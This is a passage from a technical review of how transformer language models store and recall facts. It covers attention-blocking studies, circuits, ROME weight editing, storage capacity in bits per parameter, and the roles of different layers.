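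Causal tracing identifies states that matter but doesn't show how information moves between positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced this movement in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by blocking attention. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). To stop one position from receiving information from another, they set the attention score between the two to $-\infty$, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero.

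Information can still get through other layers when attention is blocked in only one, so the experiments blocked it in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention from the last position to the other words reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers were lower. So the last position takes in the relation ("is owned by") first and information from the subject later. The order was the same when the prompt put the relation before the subject.

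By the time information moves out of the subject's hidden state, that state encodes much more about the subject. Geva and colleagues measured this by applying the logit lens to the hidden state and calculating what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. At the last subject token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above other positions. Averaging the embeddings of the name's tokens, before any layer, gives only 4.1% in GPT-2. For Joe Montana, the top tokens in GPT-J included "quarterback", "NFL" and "retired".

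This measures association, not truth. GPT-2's tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand".

To find out which components add these associations, Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive feed-forward or attention layers to zero at the last subject token. The share of related tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 fell by about 88% when they zeroed early feed-forward layers, but by less than 30% when they zeroed attention layers. This supports the role that Meng and colleagues gave to feed-forward layers, but extends it to lower layers than they emphasised. Some of the 88% drop may reflect general damage, because zeroing ten layers gives the layers above inputs unlike those in training.

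The last step is to pick one attribute out of many. Geva and colleagues projected the attention output at the last position through the output matrix and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, it was in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward outputs. That answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state, so the heads were not just copying a finished answer. Feeding the heads a subject state from an earlier layer reduced the extraction rate by up to half, so extraction depends on the enrichment.

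This account does not cover every case. For almost a third of the prompts, no attention output ranked the answer first. Even when the last position could not attend to any of the subject, attention still extracted the answer for 30.2% of the prompts. Other positions may have picked up information about the subject in lower layers and passed it on. Some answers may also be easy to guess from the relation.

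### Facts in the attention heads

An attention head multiplies the vectors it moves by a weight matrix, and that matrix could itself turn "France" into "Paris". Geva and colleagues tested this by passing the subject's token embeddings through each head's matrix and reading the result as scores for tokens. In 30.2% of the extraction cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head that ranked the right answer among its top ten for one of the subject's tokens. GPT-2 had 150 such heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the most frequent ones each encoded hundreds of subject-answer pairs.

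The test is an approximation, because in a real forward pass the heads receive enriched states rather than raw vectors. But a raw vector has not passed through any feed-forward layer, so if a head's matrix alone maps the subject's raw vector to the answer, at least part of that fact must be in the attention weights.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) traces how GPT-2 small answers questions about capitals. Two heads, in layers 9 and 10, carry the country's name to the last position. The name becomes visible in the residual stream at layer 9, and the capital overtakes it at layer 10. The head in layer 9 also maps some country names to their capitals by itself. According to the review *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), later feed-forward layers add a vector that pushes the residual stream towards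 the correct capital.

A circuit is a set of components that together reproduce a model's behaviour on some task. In one circuit for recalling facts, early feed-forward layers supply associations with the subject, attention heads select among them and sometimes supply the answer themselves, and late feed-forward layers adjust the result. If recall depends on a circuit like this one, no single layer holds the whole fact.

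### Partial contributions that add up

The selection can involve several heads. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), by Bilal Chughtai, Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda, describes four mechanisms that each add to the answer's score, three of which are types of attention head. Subject heads attend mostly to the subject and extract its attributes, including ones irrelevant to the prompt. Relation heads attend to the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers of the right kind, such as all sports. Mixed heads attend to both.

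Suppose the prompt asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, and one subject head and one relation head add the following invented scores.

| | basketball | Chicago | Nike | football | tennis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Relation head | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If these were the only tokens, the subject head alone would give "basketball" a probability of 0.41, the relation head alone would give it 0.31, and the two together would give it 0.78. Neither head alone ranks it clearly first, so Geva and colleagues, who checked the top token of a whole attention output, could have missed such contributions when they fall in different layers. Their 68.2% figure may therefore understate how much attention adds.

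This additive mechanism also suggests how a model can answer fluently without retrieving the fact. If the subject head retrieved nothing, the relation head would still raise the scores of basketball, football and tennis, and the model would name a sport.

### The lookup of athletes' sports

Geva and colleagues showed that early feed-forward layers enrich the subject, but not how they do it. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain the lookup neuron by neuron. They studied a narrow task in Pythia 2.8B, naming the sport of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. It was the smallest model they found that could do this for many athletes. Names are a good test because their parts are ambiguous. Adam Smith shares a token with Adam Driver and another with Will Smith, so the model has to combine the first name and surname before it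 can look up a fact about the person.

The team, at Google DeepMind, first reduced the model to a simpler circuit. Counting layers from 0, it works like this:

- Layers 0 and 1 bring the name's tokens together at its last position. For names of two tokens, adding one fixed vector for the first name and one for the surname does nearly as well.
- Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a hidden state from which a linear classifier can read the sport.
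- Attention heads, above all one in layer 16, read the sport from that state and send it to the last position.

The team built the classifier without training, by multiplying the weights of the layer-16 head by the rows of the output matrix for the three sports. When the classifier replaced everything from layer 16 onwards, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. At layer 6 it was already right for about 90% of the athletes. The team then removed the text around the name and replaced the output of every attention head from layer 2 upwards with its average. The classifier still reached 85% accuracy at layer 6 and up to 94% with more feed-forward layers, compared with about a third for guessing. The model evidently retrieves an athlete's sport when it processes the name, whether or not the text requires it.

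The starting point is 100% because the team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. They note that a few of these may be lucky guesses.

The team mostly failed to explain the lookup at the level of neurons. They could not assign it to particular neurons, or even to one layer, because the five feed-forward layers build on one another's outputs. Their best guess is that there may be little more to find, since arbitrary facts follow no rule and a network that stores a list of them may have no simpler structure than the list. They suggest treating the early layers as a black box that produces an embedding for a whole name, just as the vocabulary table produces one for a single token.

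This result is in some tension with the single-entity neurons that Yona and colleagues found, but a neuron that identifies an athlete would not explain how the model computes the athlete's sport. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, are more optimistic about neurons as units of analysis. They find that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, and they use gradients to trace circuits through the neurons. A short list of the neurons involved would still not explain how their weights encode the fact.

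### How the roles form during training

All the studies so far examined finished models. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed the components of OLMo-7B through training. OLMo is an open model whose developers published intermediate versions, and Hakimi and colleagues compared 40 of these with the finished model on 160 facts. Causal tracing would have taken too much computation, so they used a method that needs less. It works backwards from the output and keeps only the components whose contributions exceed a threshold.

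The model learned locations before names. It first reached 80% accuracy on facts like a country's capital after 104 billion tokens of training text, and on facts like a film's director after 293 billion. From early in training, the right name was often among the model's top ten candidates, but not yet first.

Hakimi and colleagues sorted the components by when they contributed. General ones contributed throughout the sentence, while the most specialised contributed only to the answer of one particular fact. Over training, the number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 of 1,024, and the number specific to one answer grew from 11 to 99. The answer-specific heads were also the least stable. Of all the heads that were answer-specific in the last intermediate version or the finished model, only about 20% were answer-specific in both. Hakimi and colleagues take this as a sign that heads change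 roles frequently. But the last intermediate version had been trained on 838 billion tokens and the finished model on 2.7 trillion, so more than two-thirds of the training took place between them.

Feed-forward layers mostly kept a general role. Many took on a role specific to a relation's answers when accuracy passed 80%, but they rarely stayed specialised. These results cannot show that facts are not stored in feed-forward layers, because the method treats each layer's thousands of feed-forward neurons as a single component, while it counts the layer's 32 attention heads separately. If a different set of neurons responded to each fact, the feed-forward layer would contribute to every fact and so count as general. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they used a higher threshold for feed-forward layers (0.9) than for heads (0.1).

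Attention may determine how quickly a model learns facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that when models learn attributes of individuals, recall plateaus while the attention circuits that support it form, and then improves.

### Other model families

The early tracing results all came from GPT models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho et al., 2025) repeated the experiments on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 correctly recalled facts per model. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early feed-forward layers at the last subject token had the largest effect, as in the original study. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect. Choe and colleagues conclude that early attention layers contribute more to recall than feed-forward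 layers in these models.

The results of their second experiment are inconsistent with this. They restored the hidden state but kept one component at its corrupted output in the layers where that component's effects were most concentrated. The table shows the resulting drop in the indirect effect, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Feed-forward corrupted | Attention corrupted |
|---|---|---|
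| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

By this measure, feed-forward layers matter more than attention in all four models, including the two based on Qwen, and the margin is narrowest in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues think the test underestimates attention, because information can take another route when they cut one. In a third experiment, they set the attention or feed-forward outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were still related to the subject. Zeroing early attention now substantially reduced this count in most Qwen models. It also did so in LLaMA-3.2-3B, so the results don't divide cleanly by model family. One of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results.

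Early attention could matter without storing facts. In the athlete circuit, the first layers combine the tokens of a name, so restoring their output would repair a damaged name before any lookup. If Qwen models split names into tokens differently or combine them in fewer layers, tracing would show a strong effect of early attention. Choe and colleagues list tokenisation as a possible explanation. The experiments establish that early attention is important in these models, but not that it stores the facts.

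Evidence from a later test on a Qwen model favors the feed-forward layers. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced spoken prompts through Qwen2-Audio-7B, which adds an audio encoder to a language model. They added noise to the audio naming the subject, then restored nine layers at a time. Among the feed-forward layers, those in the middle of the language model had the largest effect, while the effects of attention were modest and spread over many layers. States in the later layers of the audio encoder also had strong effects. The study covers one model and 350 facts, and it is difficult to compare directly with the work of Choe and colleagues because it uses spoken input and restores more layers at a time.

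### Limits of tracing

A state can carry an answer without being where the model stores the fact. In the Space Needle prompt, restoring the vocabulary vectors of all the subject's tokens would undo the noise completely and bring "Seattle" back to its full probability. But those vectors only identify the subject. They don't store the tower's location, and later layers use them to produce the answer. The same could be true, to a lesser degree, of the state at layer 15.

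Meng and colleagues' test with corrupted feed-forward outputs shows that the model needs feed-forward computation at the subject's last token. But the model might need that computation to recognise that the tokens name a particular tower, while an attention head in a later layer contributes the link to Seattle. This is plausible for some facts, because some heads turn raw subject vectors into answers.

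Parallel paths are another difficulty. If two heads can each deliver "Seattle" without the other, removing one has no effect, but restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the answer back in full. If the model needs both heads, removing one destroys the answer and restoring only one doesn't recover it. Restoring and removing can therefore disagree even when both experiments are sound, and a small effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. The results for Qwen resemble the first case, since restoring attention has a large effect, cutting it in selected layers has a small one, and removing five layers at once has a large one again. Later components can also take over the work of a missing one, and Hakimi and colleagues give such self-repair as one reason for choosing a method that removes nothing.

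Most of these studies kept only facts that the model recalled correctly, so they do not show how the hidden states differ when recall fails. Finding that out requires comparing correct answers with wrong ones.

Causal tracing also does not establish which weights a researcher would have to change to alter a fact. Bau Lab's teaching notes, *Factual Association*, describe experiments in which researchers changed a model's answer by editing weights in a different location from the one causal tracing had identified.

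## Testing the storage claim by editing weights and training small models

Causal tracing replaces states during a forward pass but doesn't change the weights, so it can't show directly which weights store a fact. Some researchers edit some of a trained model's weights and check whether one fact changes while the rest stay the same. Others train small models on invented facts, so they know exactly what each model had to learn. They can also leave out the feed-forward layers from the start of training.

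### Rewriting one fact

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis about the middle layers with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes only the second matrix of one feed-forward layer. This matrix, $W$, has the neurons' values as its columns. Let $k$ be the vector of all the neurons' coefficients at the subject's last token. The layer's output is then $Wk$. Meng and colleagues call $k$ the subject's key and $Wk$ its value, so in the next few paragraphs "key" and "value" refer to the whole layer, not to single neurons.

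The edited matrix $W'$ has to return a new value $v$ for this key and change the output for other keys as little as possible. Put the other keys side by side in a matrix $K_0$ and their values in $V_0$. The task is to minimise $\|W'K_0 - V_0\|^2$ subject to $W'k = v$. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

$$(W'K_0 - V_0)K_0^\top = L\,k^\top,$$

where the vector $L$ comes from the constraint. Write $C = K_0K_0^\top$. If the original $W$ already fits the other keys as well as possible, then $V_0K_0^\top = WC$, and the equation becomes $W'C = WC + Lk^\top$. Multiplying by the inverse of $C$, which is symmetric, gives the edit:

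$$W' = W + L\,(C^{-1}k)^\top, \qquad L = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}.$$

Requiring $W'k = v$ gives the formula for $L$. The edit adds a column times a row, which is a rank-one matrix. $C$ is the covariance of the keys, computed without subtracting their mean, up to a constant factor that cancels out. Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text.

As an example, take $W$ and $C$ to be the identity matrix, $k = (1,0)$ and $v = (0,1)$. The layer currently returns $(1,0)$ for this key, so $L = (0,1)-(1,0) = (-1,1)$ and

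$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited matrix returns $(0,1)$ for the key $(1,0)$, as intended, and still returns $(0,1)$ for the key $(0,1)$. But for a subject with the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, it now returns $(0, 1.4)$ instead of $(0.6, 0.8)$. The edit changes the output for other subjects in proportion to how much their keys overlap with the edited one.

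The covariance $C$ reduces this leakage where it would do the most harm. Suppose the first coefficient is often large, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the subject's key is $(1,1)$. The key $(1,0)$ then receives 20% of the change and $(0,1)$ receives 80%. If $C$ were the identity, each would receive half.

To find a subject's key, Meng and colleagues run the name through the model after each of 50 short random texts and average the coefficients. They use gradient descent to find the new value, a vector that makes the model give the new answer when the vector replaces the layer's output. They add a penalty for changing how the model continues "[subject] is a". They then apply the formula.

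"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME on CounterFact, the paper's own collection of false statements to which the model initially assigns a low probability. An edit succeeds if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one. The paraphrase score applies the same criterion to reworded prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer remains more probable than the false one. The table gives percentages for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL.

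| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |

On GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9%. The success criterion is lenient, but the edits passed it by a wide margin in GPT-2 XL, where the false answer's probability exceeded the true answer's by 97.9 percentage points on average, and by 62.7 on paraphrases. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he worked with "a fellow physician". It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy. The edits work in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when the prompt asks for Seattle's landmark.

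These results show that one matrix can hold a new association that survives rewording, but not that the same matrix held the old one. The search for $v$ runs through all later layers and finds whatever vector produces the new answer. That vector might outweigh a fact stored elsewhere. Meng and colleagues' better argument is that where the edit was made mattered. Edits generalised best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18, roughly where tracing had found the largest effects. Edits to attention weights in late layers made the model repeat the new answer but did not generalise.

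### Does tracing predict where to edit?

That comparison averaged over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made it separately for each fact. The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J knows, such as the Autonomous University of Madrid being in Spain, and used ROME to replace each answer with a false one, such as Sweden. They repeated this at nine of the model's 28 layers. For each fact and layer, they also calculated the tracing effect, the share of the answer's lost probability that returns after restoring the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large.

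Edits were no more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict edit success. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

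The contrast is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for scores based on paraphrases and similar subjects, for GPT-2 XL, and for other editing methods.

Hase and colleagues also tested edits that more closely resembled tracing. They tried to erase facts, strengthen them, and restore the output the model gives when noise hides the subject. In the variant closest to tracing, they added the noise and trained the model to give the right answer anyway. Tracing results predicted edit success best in that variant, but they explained only about 3% more of the variance in success than the choice of layer did.

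These results have two possible explanations. Tracing may find only states that carry the fact, not the place where it is stored, since the Space Needle example showed that a state can carry what another component retrieved. Or tracing may well find the store, but an edit elsewhere can override it. For example, if layers 16 to 20 each add 1 to the score of "Spain", an edit at layer 6 that ends up adding 8 to the score of "Sweden" will outweigh them, even if those five layers work exactly as before. Hase and colleagues favour this second explanation and suggest that many layers could store a fact, though only some do. One difficulty they point out is that later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, which makes it surprising that information can enter the residual stream at so many depths and still work.

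The two readings are compatible, and under either one, a successful edit is weak evidence about where the model stored the original fact. Tracing did help identify which token to edit. It pointed to the subject's last token, and ROME works better there than at other tokens.

ROME's algebra isn't specific to feed-forward layers either. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies it to linear maps inside Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, on the grounds that any linear map can act as an associative memory. The derivation needs only a matrix, a key and a target output, which fits the override reading.

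### Counting the bits a model stores

Training a model from scratch avoids the problem of hidden copies. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person has a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city, almost all chosen at random so that a model can't guess them from other facts. Whatever the model gets right beyond chance must therefore be stored in its weights.

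Leaving out the name, one person's details amount to 47.6 bits, the logarithm to base 2 of the number of possible combinations. For a model with $P$ parameters trained on $N$ people, Allen-Zhu and Li define the capacity in bits per parameter as

$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2 N_0 + \log_2 S_0 - \frac{p_1 + p_2}{\ln 2}\right).$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million), $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of details, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's average losses on a name and on a person's details. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts these losses to bits. A perfect model has $p_2 = 0$ and is credited with all 47.6 bits. Partial knowledge also counts, so a model that has narrowed a birth city from 200 candidates to two equally likely ones is credited with 6.6 of the 7.6 bits.

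GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Storing the facts about a million people, including their names, takes about 55 million bits, so a model that stores 2 bits per parameter would need roughly 27 million parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 2-bit figure with a later estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models, and treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range.

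A model can store a fact and still fail to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models could answer the test questions when each person's biography appeared in many wordings. When each person had only one fixed biography, the models could recite it but answered almost none of the questions, although they had stored nearly as many bits as the models trained on varied wordings. Low-quality text also reduced the capacity for useful facts. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless and each useful fact appeared 100 times, that capacity fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful texts with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

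### Models without feed-forward layers

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained models with feed-forward layers a quarter of the usual size, and models with none at all. When each fact was presented 1,000 times in training, both kinds still stored about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 presentations, shrinking the layers made almost no difference, but removing them reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

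The experiment shows that when a model is trained without feed-forward layers, its attention weights (or vocabulary vectors) store just as many bits of fact per parameter, given enough repetition. This doesn't make feed-forward layers redundant, because they hold two-thirds of the parameters in each layer of the stack. At 2 bits per parameter, a model without them stores only about a third as much. The experiment also didn't test removing them from a finished model, which would almost certainly ruin the model.

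Allen-Zhu and Li interpret the gap at 100 presentations as slower learning, since it disappears with more training. In ordinary training text, famous facts may appear thousands of times and obscure ones far less often, so feed-forward layers may be most useful for rarer facts. However, these models were trained only on biographies. In a general language model, attention also has to handle grammar, reference and long documents, which may leave less room for facts.

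Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, explain mathematically why either kind of weight will do. Give each input $x$ a random vector $e_x$ of length 1 with $d$ entries, and each possible answer $y$ another such vector $u_y$. To store the answer $f(x)$ for every input, add up one matrix per association:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,e_x^\top.$$

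Multiplying $W$ by $e_x$ returns the right answer's vector plus interference from every other association. The interference stays small because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With $N$ associations, the right answer scores about 1, while a wrong answer typically scores around $\pm\sqrt{N}/d$. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $N = 10{,}000$, that is $\pm 0.1$, small enough for the right answer to score highest every time. If the input vectors had to be exactly perpendicular, the matrix could store only 1,000 associations. Nichani and colleagues prove that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, $d^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, provided that no two inputs share an answer. They prove a similar result for a feed-forward layer with one hidden layer of neurons.

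Nichani and colleagues next consider a single-layer transformer. Its input contains one subject and one relation among meaningless tokens, and it has to produce the matching answer. For example, 10,000 subjects and 10 relations make 100,000 facts. They prove that suitable weights exist if the number of either attention parameters or feed-forward parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. If the attention heads' value matrices store the facts, the model needs no feed-forward layer, but its vectors must be long enough for the number of relations and the number of answers per relation. If the feed-forward layer stores the facts, attention only has to find the subject and the relation.

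A proof that such weights exist doesn't show that training will produce them. Nichani and colleagues also analysed the training of a simplified model with one attention head, and found that it learns in stages. In one, which they call the hallucination stage, the model answers from the relation alone. Asked for the capital of a particular country, for instance, it spreads probability over all the answers that fit "capital of". A large model might behave similarly if its relation heads worked but its lookup of the subject failed.

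### Building a layer that stores facts

Some researchers calculate a layer's weights directly from a list of facts instead of training the layer and then trying to interpret it. They aim to use as few parameters as information theory allows. If each of $F$ facts has one of $M$ possible answers, the list contains $F\log_2 M$ bits. With a fixed number of bits per parameter, a layer therefore needs at least a constant times $F\log M$ parameters to be able to store every possible list of this kind. For 100,000 facts with 1,000 possible answers each, that is about a million bits, or half a million parameters at 2 bits each. Trained models appear to scale at this optimal rate. The theoretical guarantee for Nichani and colleagues' feed-forward construction falls short of this rate by a factor that grows with the eleventh power of $\log F$.

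*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) builds a layer from an encoder that turns each key into a short code for its answer and a linear decoder that expands the code into a full-length vector. These layers reach the optimal rate for some sets of vectors and use 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the earlier construction.

Capacity also depends on how easy the answers are to tell apart. Suppose one answer has the vector $(1,0)$ and another has $(2,0)$. If the layer outputs $(1,0)$ for the first answer, that answer scores 1 and the other scores 2, so the model gives the wrong one. The layer has to output $(-1,0)$ instead. Dugan and colleagues define a measure of this difficulty that predicts the required layer size with an $R^2$ above 97%, for both trained and constructed layers.

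In July 2026, a largely overlapping team published a simpler design. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, start from a gated layer without the Swish function, fill its first two matrices with random numbers and calculate only the last one from the facts. For an input $z$, the output is approximately

$$\sum_i v_{f(i)}\,(k_i\cdot z)^2,$$

where $k_i$ is the key of fact $i$ and $v_{f(i)}$ the vector of its answer. This is Nichani and colleagues' sum of associations with squared similarities. Squaring helps because it shrinks interference. A key with a similarity of 0.1 to the input contributes with a weight of only 0.01.

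Garcia and colleagues focus on the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of its closest competitor. For evenly spread random vectors, with $m$ neurons and vectors of length $d$, they prove that the smallest margin is at least

$$1 - c\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

for some constant $c$. If the number of facts doubles, $md$ has to slightly more than double to keep the same margin. This is the optimal rate, and the proof extends to unevenly spread vectors like those in real models, at some cost in capacity. Trained layers still store more facts per parameter than constructed ones. Garcia and colleagues also prove that any feed-forward layer with a suitable covariance can be rewritten as a memory of this kind. Because that holds for almost any layer, whatever it does, it is no evidence that a trained layer stores facts.

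Both teams found that storing facts in a layer does not ensure that a transformer can use them. Attention delivers an imperfect copy of the key, and if the right answer scores 1.00 and the next one 0.99, a small disturbance changes the answer. Garcia and colleagues inserted layers of increasing width into a transformer block they had already trained. Even when a layer answered every exact key correctly, the block made errors until the layer's margin, the gap between those two scores, was clearly above zero. With enough margin, the block recalled facts at the optimal rate, using 15 to 63 times fewer parameters than with the earlier construction. Dugan and colleagues had to modify the transformer to get it to use their layers, and they describe a trade-off between how much a layer stores and how usable it is.

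Both teams then replaced the entire feed-forward layer of a small transformer with one that stored different facts. In Dugan and colleagues' test, the transformer gave the new answers accurately without further training, and its loss on other tokens rose by only about 3%. Garcia and colleagues' swap was nearly perfect at changing 10% of the facts and leaving the rest alone, while existing editing methods scored as low as 30%. This is better evidence of storage than a ROME edit, because the old layer is gone and can't contribute to the answer. But the experiments used synthetic facts and transformers designed to keep those facts in one layer. General language models spread recall over many layers, so this swap wouldn't work on them.

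### Giving the model a separate memory

Another test is to give a large model another place to store facts. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, added a lookup module called Engram to two layers of a 27-billion-parameter model. At each position, Engram uses the last two or three tokens to select vectors from a very large table and adds them to the residual stream. A gate computed from the hidden state reduces their contribution when they don't fit the context. To keep the model's total size the same, they removed 17 of the 72 feed-forward "experts" that each layer chooses from for every token.

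When Cheng and colleagues switched Engram off in the finished model, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual benchmarks, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. Their conclusion that Engram is the main store of the model's factual knowledge is too strong. The comparison model without Engram scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, against 50.7% for the model with it, so feed-forward experts can supply nearly all of this knowledge when no table is available. The drop to 29% also includes general damage, since the remaining layers had learned to rely on the module. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch between training and testing.

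The loss may come partly from a failure to recognise names. Engram's gate opened most for phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", which the table can identify in one step. Without the table, a transformer needs several layers to work out that the tokens of "Diana, Princess of Wales" refer to one person. If switching off the table stops the model from recognising the name, later layers can't retrieve facts about the person even if they still store them. Cheng and colleagues mention other designs, such as memory layers, which build large trainable key-value stores into the network.

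### Ability, tendency and necessity

It is now beyond reasonable doubt that feed-forward layers can store facts. When researchers swap one of these layers in a small transformer and its answers change accordingly, the facts must have been in the swapped weights. But transformers do not need these layers to store facts, since models trained without them store as many bits per parameter.

Neither editing nor small models can settle whether feed-forward layers usually store the facts in large models trained on ordinary text. As a rough estimate from parameter counts, classic feed-forward layers would hold two-thirds of the facts and attention one-third if facts were spread evenly over all the weights in the stack. But 2 bits per parameter is an average over a whole model and doesn't show that the spread is even. Direct evidence has to come from the tracing and ablation experiments on trained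 models, most of which find a larger role for feed-forward layers but also find attention heads that map subjects to answers. The advantage of feed-forward layers at 100 presentations suggests that the tendency to store facts there is strongest for less common facts, which a model is also more likely to get wrong.

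## What the early, middle and late layers do

In causal tracing experiments, early and middle layers have the largest effects on recalled facts, but some methods for making models more factual are based on the premise that facts are in the upper layers. Experiments support both views. Specifying the token position and measuring method along with the layer resolves most of the conflict, but some of it comes from a real difference in what the layers do.

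### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) either deleted one layer, so that the residual stream passed it unchanged, or swapped two neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They then compared each altered model's next-token predictions with the original ones on a million tokens of text.

Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions, spreading the probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but much less in GPT-2. When layers in between were deleted or swapped, the models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy without retraining, and swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues suspect that the residual stream lets a model work like an ensemble of shallow networks, so that losing one rarely changes the prediction.

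This robustness is weak evidence about where facts are stored. Most tokens in ordinary text don't depend on any particular fact, so if a single layer stored the location of the Space Needle, deleting that layer would hardly affect average performance.

From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

1. In detokenization, early attention heads look mostly at the last few tokens and combine the pieces of a word or name. The first two layers of the athlete circuit do this with first names and surnames.
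2. In feature engineering, which lasts until about the middle of the stack, the layers add information about the text, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction.
3. In prediction ensembling, the lens's distribution moves quickly towards the final one. "Prediction neurons", whose values strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, become common and peak at about 85% of the depth.
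4. In residual sharpening, "suppression neurons", whose values strongly lower the scores of a few tokens, outnumber prediction neurons in the last layers.

This sequence of stages fits the change from shallow to semantic keys that Geva and colleagues saw in their 16-layer model, but Lad and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. The stages overlap, and they describe averages over many tokens. Factual recall may differ from those averages.

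### Whether later layers build on earlier ones

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied how much later layers depend on earlier ones in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time, mostly on ten maths word problems, and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream. For example, if a layer normally adds $(3,4)$ but adds $(3,3)$ after the skip, the change has length 1 and the normal addition has length 5, so the relative change is 0.2.

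Skipping a layer in the first half greatly changed what the later layers computed, while skipping one in the second half changed it little, although it affected the model's output just as much. The second half therefore seems to make many separate corrections to the prediction. Around the midpoint, layers also began to add less relative to the size of the residual stream, and what they added tended to reinforce its contents, whereas many earlier layers had partly cancelled them.

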